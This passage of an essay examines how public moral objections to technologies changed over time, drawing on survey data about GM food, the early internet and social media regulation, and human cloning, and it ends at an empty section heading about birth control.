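People's answers in 2005 about what would make them buy GM food give some idea of how many objections were conditional. Of the five reasons offered, the most persuasive were better health, less pesticide residue and less harm to the environment. A lower price and official approval persuaded few people. The share who rejected all five ranged from about 5% to 55% across countries, and was among the highest in Austria, Greece and Germany. People who accepted one reason tended to accept several.

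### Did European concern fall by more than half?

In 2005, 63% of EU citizens worried about GM ingredients in food, and in 2019 only 27% were concerned. Ichim describes this as steadily increasing acceptance and uses it to argue for looser regulation.

The two figures almost certainly come from different kinds of question. In the older surveys, people rated how worried they were about each risk on a list, so they could say they were worried about all of them. Faunalytics' *Special Eurobarometer*, a summary of the 2010 survey, reports that 66% of people were "very" or "fairly" worried about GM organisms in food. The European Food Safety Authority's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025) uses the newer format, in which respondents first said which of fifteen topics they had heard of, then chose up to five of those that concerned them most. Someone who was very worried about GM food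 but more worried about five other topics would not count as concerned. The 2019 results, also from a list of fifteen topics, seem to come from this format.

Answers about another risk show the same effect. In 2010, 70% were worried about residues such as antibiotics and hormones in meat, and in 2025, 36% chose them as a top concern. It is unlikely that half of the people who worried about these residues stopped worrying. GM ingredients also stayed near the middle of the list, ranking seventh out of 14 in 2005, eighth out of 15 in 2019 and ninth out of 15 in 2025, when 25% chose them. Concern about GM ingredients may really have fallen a little relative to other worries, but not by anything close to half.

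Ichim's other evidence has a similar weakness. The share of Europeans who named GM organisms among their environmental worries fell from 30% in 2002 to 20% in 2007 and 19% in 2011. Yet *GMOs not as Worrisome as Environment Problems, says EU Survey* (2008), a summary by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops, reports that 58% of Europeans opposed GM organisms and 21% supported them in the survey published that year. People can stop thinking about a technology that is barely present in their country and still oppose it. Ichim's article also reports that average support for GM food in the EU fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010.

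### Opponents who say that benefits would not matter

Scott et al. recruited their American sample online to match the population on age, gender and income, and excluded people who did not pass two attention checks. One question identified absolutists, who would ban genetic engineering whatever its benefits. Two others asked whether a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved. Eighty percent of participants answered all three questions consistently, which suggests that people were not just ticking an extreme box at random.

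The participants also read short scenes in which someone ate modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. The average was 5.5 among absolutists, 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters. To check whether disgust accompanies any strong moral view, Scott et al. also asked about fishing that kills dolphins. Anger distinguished absolutists from other opponents on that issue, whereas disgust distinguished them on GM food.

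In three of the four scenes, people were more disgusted when the character did not know the food was modified. Scott et al. had not predicted this and suspect that people were reacting to deception by food companies. If so, part of the disgust was a conditional objection to missing labels.

Gray and Schein argued that absolutists' judgements stem from perceived harm. The original researchers rejected this criticism in a reply whose title calls the objections "theoretically and statistically faulty". Other critics have argued that the disgust people report at GM food is mostly worry and suspicion.

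A simpler problem is that the question covers "genetically engineering plants and animals" together. Europeans are less supportive of biotechnology when it involves animals. In 2010, 18% supported cloning animals for food, while 27% supported GM food. Some people who would ban engineered animals no matter what may be more flexible about engineered maize.

Europe has more absolutists partly because it has more opponents. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a conference talk, gave these shares of each whole national sample:

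| Country | Supporters | Opponents who are not absolutists | Absolutists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

Fewer people seem to rule out GM food when they hear about a specific product with a specific benefit. Taken literally, the figures above mean that at least seven in ten Germans could not be won over by any benefit. But in 2005 at most 55% of people in any EU country rejected all five reasons for buying GM food, and in 2010 most people in 24 EU countries, including Austria, supported cisgenic apples. This is not a strict test, because the surveys are years apart and buying is different from banning. The 2019 talk itself reports that opposition responds to arguments that counter the moral objection. People who hold a moralised attitude may be hard to move with facts about risk but easier to move by other means.

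### Why Europe and the United States went different ways

In 1990 the EU adopted a directive under which genetic modification itself triggered a special review. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat GM foods much like any others unless the product differed in some important way. Within a few years, American farmers were planting millions of acres of GM crops, and shops sold the resulting food without labeling it as GM.

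European governments stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, under an unofficial moratorium. Applications for field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. The EU then required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. The US Congress did not pass a national disclosure law until 2016, and companies had until 2022 to comply.

Food scares are a popular explanation for Europe's resistance, but they can't explain the differences between countries. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, and the first shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn. Gaskell thinks BSE helps explain why Europeans in 1999 were neutral about GM crops but opposed to GM food. But Britain, which had by far the most BSE, also had the highest support for GM food in the EU in 2010. Austria and Denmark had almost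 no BSE in 1996, when their support was already among the lowest.

Campaigners probably mattered more. Between 1996 and 1999, support fell from 49% to 21% in Greece, which had an intensive national campaign with supermarket boycotts. It fell only from 47% to 42% in Germany, where the government was backing the industry. In a 2020 report quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that favours biotechnology, the US agriculture department accused anti-biotechnology groups of "consistent fear-mongering" and blamed them for the shape of EU rules. But some groups campaigned mainly on damage to the environment, while the wider public cared more about safe food and having a choice, so campaigners did not simply pass on their own concerns.

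Retailers responded to public unease by withdrawing GM products. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well at first. Then a small chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace announced that its own products would contain no GM ingredients. Its rivals did the same, mostly to stay competitive. In Gaskell's focus groups, people took these withdrawals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

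Trade also contributed to the dispute, because the imports arrived before Europe had settled its rules, and shoppers had no choice about them. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. But protecting European farmers from foreign competition is a weak explanation for the rules. Of the 202 approvals the EU granted by 2018, 99 were for food, 100 for animal feed and only three for cultivation. European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soy, and their meat and milk need no GM label.

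Trust in scientists and industry rose substantially between 1999 and 2005, while support for GM food fell in most countries, so distrust does not explain the decline well.

Institutions best explain why the laws came to differ so much. National governments vote on EU approvals, so sceptical countries could hold up a crop for everyone. By 2010 six countries also had bans, under a safeguard clause, on crops that the EU had approved. Support tended to be lower in those countries and higher where farmers grew GM crops, but Hungary banned them with 32% support and Romania grew them with 16%. Bans may also have persuaded people that the crops were dangerous. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing a crop without citing new evidence of danger.

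Public opinion differed less between America and Europe than the law did. According to figures from the 2019 talk, 65% of Americans and 83% of Germans opposed genetic engineering, yet nearly all American soybeans are GM, while German farmers grow no GM crops. In 2005, Americans saw GM food as more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did. But in a 2015 Pew survey cited by Scott et al., only 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of members of the country's main scientific association. American companies did not need the public's approval, because regulators allowed the crops and shoppers mostly could not tell which products contained them.

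### Gene editing and Golden Rice

New genomic techniques, such as CRISPR, can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way needed the same approval as GM plants. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to treat many of them like conventional crops if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, which still needed formal votes. Under the deal, the plants that qualify would be exempt from most GM rules. Their seed would be labelled, but food made from them would not. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would stay under the stricter rules.

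The distinction in the deal resembles the one that made cisgenic apples more popular. In EFSA's 2025 survey, 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing among their main concerns about food, which suggests that the public is not yet alarmed. But respondents could choose only topics they had heard of, and only 37% had heard of this one. Roughly a quarter of those who knew about it seem to have picked it, compared with about four in ten of those who knew about GM ingredients. Selling edited food without labels would repeat one of the conditions that people resented in the 1990s.

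Golden Rice offers a benefit to the people who eat it. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Its developers also arranged for poor farmers to grow it without paying royalties and to save their seed, which removes much of the complaint about corporate profit. If corporate profit and the lack of benefit to eaters had been the main objections to genetically modified crops, resistance should have faded.

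In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing of Golden Rice. Greenpeace, a Filipino farmers' network and others took the government to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. Citing the constitutional right to a healthy environment, the court halted planting until the authorities could prove that the rice was safe and met every legal requirement. The court's objection is formally conditional, so better evidence could satisfy it. That evidence may not satisfy the people who brought the case, since some of them oppose GM crops altogether.

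## How did moral worries about the internet change with use?

Most American shoppers never chose GM food, but people had to choose to go online, and many quickly did. In 1995, 42% of American adults had never heard of the internet, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet & Tech*. The share who went online rose from 14% that year to 36% in 1997 and 54% around the turn of the century, as Altman, Benson and colleagues (2001) report in *Whom to Protect And How*. By 2018 it was 89%.

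Moral worries about the internet broadened rather than faded as more people used it. In the 1990s, many people worried about particular dangers online, but few objected to the internet itself. Broader criticism came about twenty years later, when nearly everyone was online, and much of it was about social media.

### What people feared in the 1990s

Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995) surveyed about 4,000 people in mid-1995, when 3% of Americans had ever used the web. It found that two-thirds liked computers and technology and 4% disliked them. Half the public worried at least somewhat that computers were being used to invade their privacy, and 52% favoured laws to bar pornography from the internet, while 41% opposed them.

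A 1999 poll that Altman and colleagues analysed has more detail on these fears:

| Issue | Call it a major problem | Want the government to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous strangers contacting children | 85% | 79% |
| Pornography available to children | 84% | 75% |
| Information on making bombs and other weapons | 73% | 75% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 54% |

People feared strangers online partly because a child could not see who was writing. They also worried about isolation, and 58% said computers had led people to spend less time with family and friends. Yet 68% thought the internet was making life better, and 14% thought it was making life worse. For television, which had been in American homes for about fifty years, the figures were 46% and 34%.

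These objections were mostly conditional. Only about a third of Americans wanted more regulation of the internet industry or of online content in general, but 60% would restrict threatening content such as pornography and bomb-making instructions, even if that somewhat limited free speech. Joseph Turow, who led a survey of parents with home computers, said these parents were "juggling the dream and the nightmare of the Internet". In that survey, the University of Pennsylvania's *National Survey Shows Parents Deeply Fearful About the Internet's Influence*, 78% were concerned that their children might see explicit material.

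People who used the internet were less worried than people who didn't. In 1995, 44% of online users and 51% of non-users worried about computers invading their privacy, and in 1999 about half of users and 65% of non-users wanted the internet regulated more than television and newspapers. Users may have been less worried before they went online, so experience may not explain the difference. Early users were younger and better educated than other Americans, and Times Mirror found them more tolerant than people of similar backgrounds who stayed offline.

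### The cyberporn scare of 1995

Time magazine's cover story of 3 July 1995, on "cyberporn", was based on a study from Carnegie Mellon University by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate in electrical engineering. According to an account quoted by Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, the study's main flaw was that most of its data came from private bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults by credit card. These boards were not part of the internet, and children could not easily get into them.

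Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, counted 68 such boards. He compared the study to judging all printed matter by the adult bookshops of Times Square.

Time's *Online Erotica* included figures that should have calmed its readers. It reported that pornographic images made up about 3% of messages on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and that Usenet made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Based on these figures, pornographic images on Usenet made up about a third of one per cent of internet traffic, though this is only a rough estimate because image files are much bigger than text messages.

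Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa nevertheless told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic, according to ClariNews (1995). He had merged two findings. The 83.5% described pictures in the Usenet groups where people shared image files, while most of the 900,000 items came from the bulletin boards. The study was cited in support of S. 892, a bill on online pornography that never became law (Congressional Record, 26 June 1995). In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, called it the worst of his career "by far".

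Elon University's *Elmer-DeWitt, Phillip* names the stir over the article as one motive for the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It can't have been the original motive, because the Senate had approved an early version of the bill 84 to 16 on 14 June 1995, before the issue came out. The Times Mirror interviews also began in May, so the article probably had little effect on the narrow majority for a ban. Politicians could quote a number from the flawed study to support what they already wanted to do.

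### Congress bans indecency and protects platforms

The Act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under eighteen, or to display "patently offensive" material online where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down both provisions in Reno v. ACLU. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so obeying the law would have meant withholding material that adults had a right to see. The Court left in place the ban on obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect.

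Another part of the Act, Section 230, survived because the plaintiffs had not challenged it. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post. The court reasoned that because Prodigy removed some messages, it was acting as a publisher of the rest. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from such lawsuits, so the ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

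Section 230 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, and from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. It does not cover what companies write themselves, federal crimes, or copyright. Congress passed the law that contains it largely to keep pornography from children, but the law became best known for shielding platforms from lawsuits.

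Two years after the court's decision, three-quarters of Americans still wanted the government to do something about children's access to pornography. Altman and colleagues predicted that politicians would struggle to meet this demand without violating the First Amendment. They did for a long time, but in June 2025, thirty years after the Times Mirror survey, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

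### Is the internet good for society?

No pollster seems to have asked regularly whether using the internet is morally permissible, probably because hardly anyone would have said no. The closest repeated questions are about whether the internet does good. Pew's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good* (Smith and Olmstead, 2018) gives the American results, and *From apps to AI search* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, gives the British ones.

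| View | Who answered | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has mostly been good for society | American internet users | 76% (2014) | 70% (2018) |
| The internet has mostly been bad for society | American internet users | 15% (2014) | 14% (2018) |
| The internet has mostly been good for me | American internet users | 90% (2014) | 88% (2018) |
| The internet is good for society | British adults | 40% (2024) | 33% (2025) |
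| The personal benefits of being online outweigh the risks | British adults | 71% (2023) | 65% (2025) |

The share of Americans who called the internet good for society fell slightly, but the share who called it bad did not grow. Instead, the share who volunteered that it was a mixture rose from 8% to 14%. Among all American adults, including those offline, 65% called the internet good for society in 2018, close to the 68% who said in 1999 that it was making life better. The two questions were worded differently, but the results show no sign of a collapse in approval.

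British opinion moved faster, falling seven points in a year. The British levels are much lower than the American ones, but this may be because Pew made people choose between "good" and "bad" unless they insisted on another answer. Meanwhile, *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) found that British adults were spending about four and a half hours a day online, ten minutes more than the year before, and that 95% of people aged 16 and over had the internet at home.

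The share of Americans calling the internet good for society fell fastest among those aged 65 and over, from 78% to 64% in four years, compared with 79% to 74% among those under thirty. Four years is too short for cohort replacement to explain the drop among older people. They were taking up smartphones and social media quickly at the time, so their approval fell as their use grew. In Britain, *Faith in the internet is fading among young Brits* reports a larger fall among people aged 18 to 34, from 42% to about a third, than among older people, from 38% to 34%.

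The gap between the two Pew questions shows that in 2018 at least 18% of American internet users thought the internet had been good for them personally but did not think it had been good for society. People who object only to its effect on society have no reason to stop using it, but may still want a law to regulate it.

### Social media, phones and data

"The internet" includes email, banking and maps as well as more criticized services such as social media. In 2020 Pew found that 64% of Americans thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country. That is more than four times the share who had called the internet bad for society two years earlier, although the 2020 question was about current events and the earlier one was about the overall balance of good and bad.

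Among the minority who called the internet bad for society in 2018, 25% said it isolated people or took up too much of their time, 16% mentioned false information and 14% mentioned harm to children. Isolation and harm to children were old worries, but the only kind of false information among the nine problems on the 1999 list was false advertising.

The way people use social media has changed more than the number of people who use it. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* found that 89% of British internet users are on at least one platform, but the share of adult users who post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49%. People may be posting less because they distrust the platforms, or because the platforms now show them more videos by strangers.

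Smartphones raise a separate worry about when and how long people are online. Ofcom found that 15% to 24% of the time children aged 8 to 14 spent on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp was between 9pm and 5am. Moving a child's social media to a family computer would prevent much of this late-night use, but banning the child's accounts would not stop late-night gaming.

People have worried about data collection for as long as the internet has been public. In 1999, 81% of Americans who went online were concerned about their privacy. The next year, a White House drug policy office was found using cookies, small files that identify a visitor's browser, to follow people's searches for information about drugs. The government then banned cookies from its own websites, as Pew Research Center's *Americans want a privacy guarantee* recounts. But concerns about privacy rarely determine what people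 think of the internet as a whole. Only 5% of those who called it bad for society gave privacy as their main reason.

### Another panic, or a better-founded worry?

The psychologist Amy Orben thinks much of the alarm about phones and social media repeats earlier alarms. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Radio dramas no longer cause such alarm, and many parents would now be pleased if their children listened to them.

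Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with some existing trouble among the young, such as violence or depression.
2. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether it harms all children, and only later which children and which uses.
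4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to that.

Orben's cycle, in which alarm grows as a technology spreads and evidence never settles it, differs from the account in which people are alarmed and then learn to approve. The worry about radio may have ended because television came along, so its disappearance does not prove that radio was harmless. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, argues that early concerns have repeatedly turned out to be inaccurate once a technology was in mass use. But in 1999, 34% of Americans still thought television was making life worse.

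Orben's own research is the best-known evidence that the current alarm is exaggerated. It found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents, a correlation of about 0.06, so technology use is a poor predictor of how a typical teenager feels. Future, a magazine run by technology investors, quotes a less exact summary, which says that technology use moves young people's well-being by less than half a per cent, about as much as eating potatoes. But an average over all teenagers and all kinds of screen use could hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation can't show what would happen if teenagers stopped using screens.

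The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media have damaged a generation's mental health. He points to rising rates of depression and self-harm among teenagers in several countries since the early 2010s, when smartphones became common. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

A stronger test compared American colleges, which got Facebook at different dates from 2004. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that after Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to students at colleges that did not yet have it. The average effect is small but much harder to dismiss as coincidence. The study covered college students using an early version of Facebook, so its findings may not apply to thirteen-year-olds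 watching TikTok.

Other complaints do not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Ofcom found that seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 had come across harmful content in the previous four weeks, and people can object to a company collecting personal data without permission even if nobody becomes depressed. Orben's cycle explains why people might overestimate harm to children, but it is less useful for explaining these objections.

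### Europe and Britain regulate

Orben also draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Her example was Britain's plan to make pornography sites check users' ages, which she thought risky because it would require databases of very sensitive information. The government dropped the plan in 2019, but the Online Safety Act of 2023 brought age checks back.

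Since July 2025, Ofcom's rules under the Act have required services to keep children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must also protect children from bullying and hateful material. In September 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which owns Pornhub, was complying (Ofcom, 2026).

The European Union adopted a data protection directive in 1995, when few Europeans were online, and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Under the regulation, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act, in full force since 2024, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but keeps the existing rule that platforms are not liable for illegal posts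 they don't know about.

Support for regulation has not grown everywhere. In April 2025 Pew reported that Americans had become slightly less supportive of the government or technology companies restricting false or violent content online.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's law, in force since 10 December 2025, requires platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. It doesn't punish children or parents. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*.

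The regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect, and questioned about 1,000 of these parents and children again in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results:

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
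| Children who say those without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat supportive of the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

eSafety reported separately that the share of under-16s using any social media platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked their age. Some children may also have hidden accounts from the researchers, as some apparently did from their parents.

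Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but this is weak evidence for either side of the argument between Orben and Haidt because so many children kept using social media as before. The law seems to have done more to change what families regard as normal. This was part of Haidt's case for a common age limit, since a child loses more by being the only one without an account than by being one of many. Parents' support stayed at about two-thirds even though the law was working poorly, and in June 2026 the government said it would strengthen the law, according to CNA's *Australia plans to strengthen laws banning children from social media* (2026).

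Other governments have acted without waiting for the evaluation. The United Arab Emirates announced a limit for under-15s in June 2026 (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*). Britain moved to bar under-16s the same month (Husain, 2026, *The UK has just banned social media for under-16s*), and France has legislated for a minimum age of 15. By September, there were also rules and proposals in Cyprus and elsewhere in the EU (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Social media age limits*).

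Even so, Perrino (2026) finds in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that governments more often require platforms to make their services safer by design than impose outright bans. Such rules fit what most people have said since the 1990s, that they want particular dangers dealt with but don't want to give up the internet.

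## What happened to opinion of technologies that were never widely used?

IVF, vaccination, organ transplants, GM crops and the internet all came into wide use in at least some countries, so they can't show what happens to opinion of a technology that is never widely used. Studying only widely used technologies makes early objections look more temporary than they are.

Suppose that most people condemned twenty new technologies when they first heard of them. Eight came into common use and won general acceptance. Two came into common use although most people still thought them wrong. The other ten were never widely used, and people went on condemning them. Someone who looks only at technologies in common use today will find ten that most people condemned at first, eight of which are now accepted, and may conclude that moral alarm fades 80% of the time. But it faded for only eight of the twenty,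 or 40%. The ten failures are easy to overlook because nobody uses them and pollsters have little reason to ask about them.

Around 2000, many enthusiasts expected human cloning to succeed. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who announced in 1998 that "cloning is inevitable", and the technology magazine WIRED, which promised on a 2001 cover that there would be a human clone within twelve months. The public was more sceptical. Jones and Carroll (2001), in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, report a 1998 poll in which six in ten Americans thought, correctly, that human cloning would not be commonplace by 2025.

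### Cloning and stem cells since 2001

Each year Gallup asks Americans about the morality of animal cloning and the use of embryonic stem cells, though few of them have had direct experience of either technology. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of one of the animal's body cells, so the resulting embryo has the same genes as the animal. Scottish researchers produced the first mammal cloned from an adult, Dolly the sheep, in 1996. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body, which makes them valuable for research.

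| Share calling it morally acceptable | 2001 | 2002 | 2010 | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning humans | 7% | 7% | 9% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Cloning animals | 31% | 29% | 31% | 40% | 34% | 34% | 27% |
| Medical research using stem cells from human embryos | not asked | 52% | 59% | 66% | 66% | 63% | 59% |

Moral acceptance of human cloning has never risen above 16%, even though moral views in general have become more liberal. Over the same 25 years, acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose from 40% to 62%.

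The reasons people gave in 2001 for opposing human cloning resemble the early objections to IVF. Almost seven in ten Americans said cloning humans was against God's will, a phrase Bailey also quotes from the 1969 poll on test-tube babies. The same objection therefore came before both the broad acceptance of IVF and 25 years of opposition to human cloning. More than 80% of non-religious Americans also opposed human cloning, so religion was not the whole explanation. Among people who thought human cloning was a bad idea, about a third gave religion as their reason, 22% said it would interfere with individuality, 22% feared questionable uses and 14% called the technology dangerous.

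The desire to help childless couples won much less support for cloning than for IVF. In 2001, 20% of Americans thought cloning was justified to help infertile couples, whereas 60% had favoured IVF in Gallup's 1978 poll.

Still, opposition to human cloning may be less visceral than these figures suggest. Kass, the critic of IVF, also argued that people should take their disgust at cloning seriously, but initial evidence from a study described on a BMJ blog suggests that Americans feel mainly anxious and curious about it.

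Animal cloning has a small market. Companies clone pets and livestock, and the world's champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years (Greely 2020, *Human reproductive cloning*). This trade has not made animal cloning more acceptable, but it is a weak test of whether adoption changes opinion, because so few people have encountered a cloned animal.

Acceptance of embryonic stem cell research rose by fourteen points between 2002 and 2020, mostly in the first five years, even though the research had not come into ordinary use. People may have hoped for new treatments, or their views may have shifted as part of a general liberal trend. Acceptance can rise without adoption, so when the two rise together, adoption may not be the only cause.

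The share objecting did not grow during the later fall from 66% to 59%. According to Gallup, 31% called the research morally wrong in 2020 and 29% did in 2026. Over the same years, the share with no opinion rose from 1% to 8%, an increase of seven points, equal to the fall.

### From opposition to law

Some countries banned human cloning before Dolly the sheep was born. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) lists Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which also restricted IVF, and an Icelandic law of May 1996. Many governments followed after the news about Dolly in 1997. Britain's Act of 2001 set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. By 2007 more than fifty countries had banned attempts to create human clones, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, but about 140 UN members still had no such law, according to Progress Educational Trust's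 *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*.

Hardly anyone defended cloning babies, but governments still failed to agree on a global treaty to ban it. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that France and Germany proposed one at the UN in 2001. Some states feared that banning only the cloning of babies would implicitly endorse cloning embryos for research, while others wanted to do that research. After four years, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

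The same disagreement blocked a federal ban in the United States, according to Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws*. In January 2003, 59% of Americans wanted to ban all human cloning, 34% wanted to allow it for research, and 4% wanted no ban.

### Did rejection prevent use?

People opposed human cloning before anyone could do it. In 1997, 88% of Americans called it morally wrong, and scientists did not obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. So lack of use can't have created the opposition, though it may have helped preserve it.

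Opposition prevented some attempts to clone people. The Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told them to clone people, ran a laboratory in West Virginia until the Food and Drug Administration stopped them. They moved to the Bahamas and claimed to have cloned several babies, but never let anyone test them. Karpf argues that no university team could have cloned a child without deceiving its ethics board and risking every member's career.

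But this doesn't explain why nobody seems to have tried to clone a person in the many countries without a ban. Greely, a Stanford law professor, calls it "a real mystery", since grieving parents, ambitious scientists and vain billionaires still exist. Part of the answer may be that cloning is difficult and there are alternatives. When Chinese scientists reported the first cloned monkeys in January 2018, about 80 embryos had led to two live births. By then, researchers could make stem cells matched to a patient from skin cells, without eggs or embryos. Most infertile couples could use IVF or a donor. Human cloning might have stayed rare even if the public had approved of it.

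There has been one disputed report since. In 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of the Californian startup R3 Bio had pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*.

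We don't know whether opinion would have changed if someone had cloned a healthy child, though Bailey predicted that it would. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, some advocates of cloning wanted to act before a global ban because they expected opposition to weaken once a clone existed. A healthy child would have addressed the worry that cloning was dangerous, but in 2001 only 14% of those who thought cloning a bad idea gave that reason. The birth of Louise Brown is the best precedent for a change of mind, but there is little evidence that the public was hostile before it.

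### Other technologies that societies held back

Human cloning is one case, and an unusual one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects others in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or possible harm to other people.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated. Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, could bring $1–10 trillion in benefits a year at an annual cost of $1–10 billion. Nuclear power could have saved thousands of lives a year in some countries. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by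 more than a month.

The fact that nobody uses a technology is poor evidence that most people think it immoral, because the public was not always the obstacle. Public protest did much to stop nuclear power stations, but it was mainly climate scientists and small campaign groups who kept geoengineering experiments from happening. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers about it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Challenge trials were held back by ethics boards, which get the blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well.

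The geoengineering case shows how an objection can persist because a technology isn't used. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. IVF faced the same problem in 1971. When no one is allowed to gather the evidence that would answer a conditional objection, it can last as long as an objection in principle.

The main weakness of these examples, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the benefits might not have gone to whoever developed the technology. Cheaper, cleaner electricity is good for a whole country, but a power company can't charge for the lives it saves. If nobody stood to gain much from developing a technology, holding back didn't require resisting much temptation.

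Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that bans only delay a valuable technology. They say nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that nuclear weapons are a better test of their claim because they have no substitute. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence that a ban can last.

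Their point about substitutes is good and also applies to cloning, since IVF and reprogrammed skin cells met most of the need. Their claim about delay is much harder to test, because they can describe any abandoned technology as merely late. They also have a stake in the argument, since their company builds AI to automate work.

AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had turned down, just as Bailey looked for ones they had embraced, so both sets of examples are selected. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a longer list that includes human cloning, recreational drugs and gene drives, but calls its entries guesses. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, marks most of its cases as not investigated. "Not pursued" is also often a matter of degree. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and researchers carried out at least 60 challenge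 trials between 1970 and 2018. Such lists show that restraint happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Is the fall in acceptance of birth control real?

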